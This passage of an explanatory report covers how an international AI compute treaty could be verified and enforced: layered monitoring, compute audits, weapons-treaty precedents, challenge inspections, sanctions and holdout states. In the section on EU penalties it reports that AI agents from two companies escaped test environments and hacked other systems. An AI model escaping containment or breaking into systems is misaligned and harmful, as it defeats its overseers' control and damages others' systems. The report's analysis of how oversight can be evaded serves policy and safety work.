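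4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Each layer has to address all four ways of cheating, because even three excellent methods for checking declared runs would not detect a hidden data centre. The sensor layer, for example, also tracks chips from the factory onward, because power meters only work at sites where someone has installed them.

The layers are much more valuable if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation. A cheat escapes all three one time in eight if they are independent, but half the time if they all depend on the same compromised chip. Baker and colleagues therefore want a mixture of chips, separate devices and people. People also help protect the chips, because anyone who secretly altered a chip's design would probably need help from the manufacturer's employees, who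 could report it.

Counting six independent layers is probably generous. A small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The taps and the sensors could both depend on trusted clusters for their analysis. Chips that block forbidden work could deal with hidden sites, but only after someone had located the factories and perhaps the older chips. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" but acknowledge that the chip method is only partly redundant.

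### How soon inspectors could start

Scher and Thiergart estimated how difficult each method would be and how long states would need to design and introduce it.

| Method | Technical feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical counts | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data flow between pods | High | Under 1 year |
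| Power and network patterns, with temporary code access | High | Under 2 years |
| Location checks by timed signal | High | 2–4 years |
| Repeating samples of a run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure monitoring processor for each chip or server | Medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. It doesn't mean the method would catch a cheat. Satellite images, for example, get the top rating even though they can't identify AI chips. The estimates assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures.

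In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across scattered sites. They still found that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology. They judged that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. One scheme would require special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that all sides had verified. They also found that detailed rules for mobile AI devices, especially weapons, would remain very hard to check. Research and policy work now, they concluded, could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security.

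Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful about the near term. They say verification is likely feasible even if states need it very soon, largely because they would let inspectors enter data centres and, if necessary, read code while better tools are being developed. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, so any acceptable method has to protect those secrets. If Harack and colleagues are right about what states will tolerate, counting chips could begin soon, but checking what the chips compute would have to wait for the new hardware.

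### What companies and researchers were building in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives had signed. A few days later, the software developer Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. In a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to such work under US government leadership.

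Some of the tools are at the laboratory stage. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026). Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test bed of H100 servers for a government-funded red team, whose job is to attack the monitoring system. The red team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which should make its results more credible than a company's own demonstration. Amodo's article includes no results from either project, and both are far smaller than a frontier data centre.

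Research money was also scarce, at least until recently. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in 2024 grants for secure monitoring hardware, and expected between $2 million and $10 million more from a programme announced in 2025. Meeting Harack and colleagues' five-year forecast would presumably take much more.

Audited company records could be available sooner. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed that the United States require AI companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to outside customers, for example 70 per cent, and another 25 per cent to safety research conducted in the open. Third-party auditors would check the shares. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) later argued that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs such audits, including one that requires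 approval for each training run. Without them, a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the disclosures would work. A company logs every job, including who ran it, on which type of chip and for how many hours. It converts the hours to a common unit because newer chips do more computation per hour. It then separates work that makes models more capable from everything else and estimates how much compute stood idle. Perhaps every two weeks, it publishes the totals and describes about 30 projects chosen at random from the work it did not classify as improving capabilities. An auditor checks the disclosure. The disclosure would initially be part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and would later move to a channel with stronger penalties for false reporting.

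Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not work against a company with strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even for such a company. That might be good enough for a rule about how a company divides its compute, but the error is too large for a limit on individual runs. If it applies to total compute, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could misreport 60,000 of them, enough for two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

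The audit must also rule out compute missing from the company's logs, as Lifland points out. Auditors checking a single company could compare its logs with records of chip purchases, but under a treaty, the unlogged chips might belong to the government responsible for giving inspectors access.

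## Inspection between rivals and the response to a breach

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but an inspector looking for a test site could also spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

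*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats the episode as a warning to anyone drafting limits on AI. Each government had chosen its number based on how much doubt it could tolerate, not on a scientific calculation.

### What inspectors learn besides the answer

A state wants enough access to be sure that its rival is complying, but the same access may expose weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarises, think this dilemma explains why arms control is so rare. The problem is worst when satellites can't confirm compliance and inspectors have to enter buildings where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. Missile silos are easy to identify because they are large and fixed, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade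 secrets.

AI data centres fall somewhere in between. They are big and use a lot of power, but the same cluster of chips may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme. An inspector enforcing the 10²⁶ FLOP rule would want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. From that she could also work out how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

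Daley's main claim is that attempts to solve one part of this problem can worsen another. A government that fears spying hands over less data. Its rival then has more doubts about compliance, and politicians who dislike the agreement can use those doubts to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying. Opponents of a full nuclear test ban could point to a real technique, cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. How well it would work depended on the geology and the construction, but opponents could always assume the worst. An opponent of an AI treaty could likewise assume the worst about training runs split across hidden sites.

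Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily help, because a rival might also use software that detects forbidden runs to deduce a laboratory's schedule of experiments from a series of routine compliance reports. The rival can store those reports and analyse them again later with better AI, so the inspected state also has to worry about what future tools could reveal.

Daley's remedy is "filterability". Engineers would design the monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the inspected state could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. Network taps that give inspectors only hashes are an attempt at this. Daley admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, which fall far short of verifying a treaty. Filterability also suits declared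 data centres better than hidden ones, because an inspector searching a military base for undeclared chips would also see other things on the base.

He also wants rivals to test monitoring systems together before their negotiating positions harden. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear test detection, but the work took two decades.

### What the weapons treaties did

The Global Call cites the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties as precedents. They handle inspection very differently.

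| Agreement | Who checks | What can follow a suspected breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | IAEA inspectors check declared nuclear material and follow up tips about undeclared sites | UN Security Council sanctions, as with Iran and North Korea |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties | Each side uses satellites and, under some treaties, its own inspectors | Each side judges the other's compliance |
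| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site | The convention's council can recommend sanctions and take the case to the UN |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No standing verification body | Governments argue without an inspectorate's findings |

The record of nuclear verification is fairly good. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest systems for verifying non-proliferation, arms limits and test bans. Those systems caught every serious violation he could identify, though there were only a few. Earlier systems did worse. IAEA inspectors at first concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite their inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system.

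The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward precedent for the campaign because negotiators tried to add a verification protocol and failed, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. An AI treaty could easily run into the same disputes. If they blocked verification again, states would have banned dangerous AI without an agreed way to find out who was building it.

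*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. High-risk treaties averaged only about 14 points more than low-risk ones, and politics explained the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons did. Washington and Moscow each had the motive and the means to demand strict checks. Treaties among many states had weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. The scores measure what a treaty provides for, not how many violations it caught, and they depend on weights the researchers chose. But the pattern suggests a deal between the United States and China could have stricter inspections than the universal treaty the campaign wants.

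### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call AI arms control a "category error" in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping the number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a contract and then a phishing campaign, leaving an inspector nothing to count. They also expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, while American law would hold American companies to it. They would rather the United States unilaterally deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise, and develop AI as fast as possible.

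*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but that AI has no equivalent yet.

These are strong objections to bans on uses and behaviours, but they are weaker against a compute rule, because inspectors can count chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chips to the precursor chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking hardware, since they want export controls to cover chips "already in the wild". To show how badly today's controls leak, they cite Singapore's 2025 charges against three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters finding that at least 11 Chinese entities sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.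 Dodge and Hochberg take this as evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty, but the leaks occurred under the kind of unilateral controls they recommend.

Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He thinks checking AI chips could become no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors managed. Researchers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing what is on them, and governments would need a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. His conclusion covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips.

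Aaron Scher of MIRI favours a treaty but concedes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that AI differs from earlier cases in several ways. Private companies build most AI, not everyone considers it dangerous, and it involves far more money. The market for the ozone-depleting chemicals that governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion. A market's size and a company's share value aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. Scher thinks another difference favours a treaty. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill its builders too. That gives rivals a reason to comply only if both believe superintelligence would be this dangerous.

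Dodge and Hochberg's oldest example of failure is Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. The other powers knew about the breaches but lacked the will to respond, so the failure had little to do with verification.

### From a suspicion to a verdict

MIRI researchers set out a possible response in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². It would also prohibit clusters more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

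Under the draft, a state that suspects another of cheating notifies it and the treaty's Executive Council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the council can order a challenge inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, which is many by the standards of 1963 but few if there are thousands of suspicious buildings.

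The council is the weak point. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would order inspections only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The procedure might work well against a third country, but it would fail if one of the two powers cheated, which is the case that most worries both governments. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both powers all the treaty body's information and letting each run its own verification, so each would judge its rival's compliance for itself, as in the Cold War.

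*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests international search warrants, which would be approved by a judge whose appointment the host country had accepted. The country would give this consent before any dispute began, when it had less reason to refuse. Daley also proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. A panel trusted by all parties would publish its conclusions and margins of uncertainty while keeping sensitive methods secret.

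### Why late detection fails

Inspectors who find a banned missile can watch its owner destroy it, but a trained model is a file, and closing the data centre doesn't remove copies stored elsewhere. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 29,000 H100s takes 100 days, so other states have roughly that long to discover it and respond. If the council agreed at once, MIRI's timetable could put inspectors inside the building about a week after a complaint, but that would be too late if the first evidence was the finished model. Daley therefore wants chips to report on a run while it is happening.

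Governments also need time to respond after they find a breach, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how that time shrinks. In its example, a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause development. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. It catches up slowly because most of its initial progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader, and fewer are left to absorb as the gap closes. But both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that resumed after two years would need only 5.7 months.

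The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In the example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once catching up takes less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement never works. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. None of these changes alone would sustain the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's figures are illustrative and rest on assumed national payoffs, but they suggest a treaty should limit the growth of computing power as well as training.

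### Penalties for companies and states

The organisers of the Global Call would leave penalties to national governments, and the European Union already has some. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion.

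The Commission reportedly plans to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a developer could train and test a dangerous model before the Commission had any power over it. Requiring developers to get a licence before training would avoid that delay, but a government could still exempt its own secret project.

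If a state commits the breach, Daley suggests extra inspections first, then suspending reciprocal market access. Cutting off chips would be more direct, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. In the worst case, they say, governments could halt production altogether. A cutoff would not affect chips the violator already had. The research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them.

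The United States already uses this lever. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule addresses the cloud loophole described in Dodge and Hochberg's evidence, but it targets customers because they are Chinese, whether or not they are training anything dangerous. It also leaves the United States with less to threaten China with if China later breaks a treaty, although the United States could still offer to relax the rule in return for inspections.

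Scher uses North Korea as the example for sanctions. The Security Council has required every UN member to apply economic sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes, and most of the world has at least partly complied, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. The Council could not impose similar measures on the United States or China because both can veto them.

The MIRI draft authorises force as a last resort. A state with "credible evidence" that another is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or change the regime. The draft cites Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

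All the targets in these examples were much weaker than the attackers. Under the draft, parties would also promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but it is hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state keeping that promise after an attack on its data centres. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto any criticism of itself. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves regardless of any treaty, so clear conditions may prevent some misuse.

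### States that refuse to join

Under the MIRI draft, countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them. If they developed dangerous AI anyway, they would face sanctions and eventually the same threat of force. This assumes that the United States and China lead the coalition, but the United States is currently the most prominent holdout.

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026) reported that the White House had already said it would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global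 controls needed for AI?* (2026). Dodge and Hochberg would say that China supports rules because it is behind and intends to break them.

The two governments might still agree to warn each other about large training runs, which Daley thinks is more plausible than a cap because neither side would have to stop. The US–China channel for AI incidents could be a first step, although it covers accidents and not planned runs. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

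A coalition that included neither the United States nor China could not pause frontier development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. But other countries have some influence over American companies. The EU can restrict sales in its market regardless of Washington's position on a treaty. ASML is Dutch, and two of the three memory makers are South Korean, so the Dutch and South Korean governments could in theory set conditions on exports. Using this influence would mean confronting the United States, which few governments are likely to be willing to do.

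Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not a UN member, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

The coalition could also start inspecting data centres on its own territory. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors visited research reactors before they had access to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. American companies run data centres in several of the countries that signed September's call for control of frontier AI, so inspectors could practise on some of the relevant hardware without a US signature. The companies could respond by moving their most sensitive training runs to the US.
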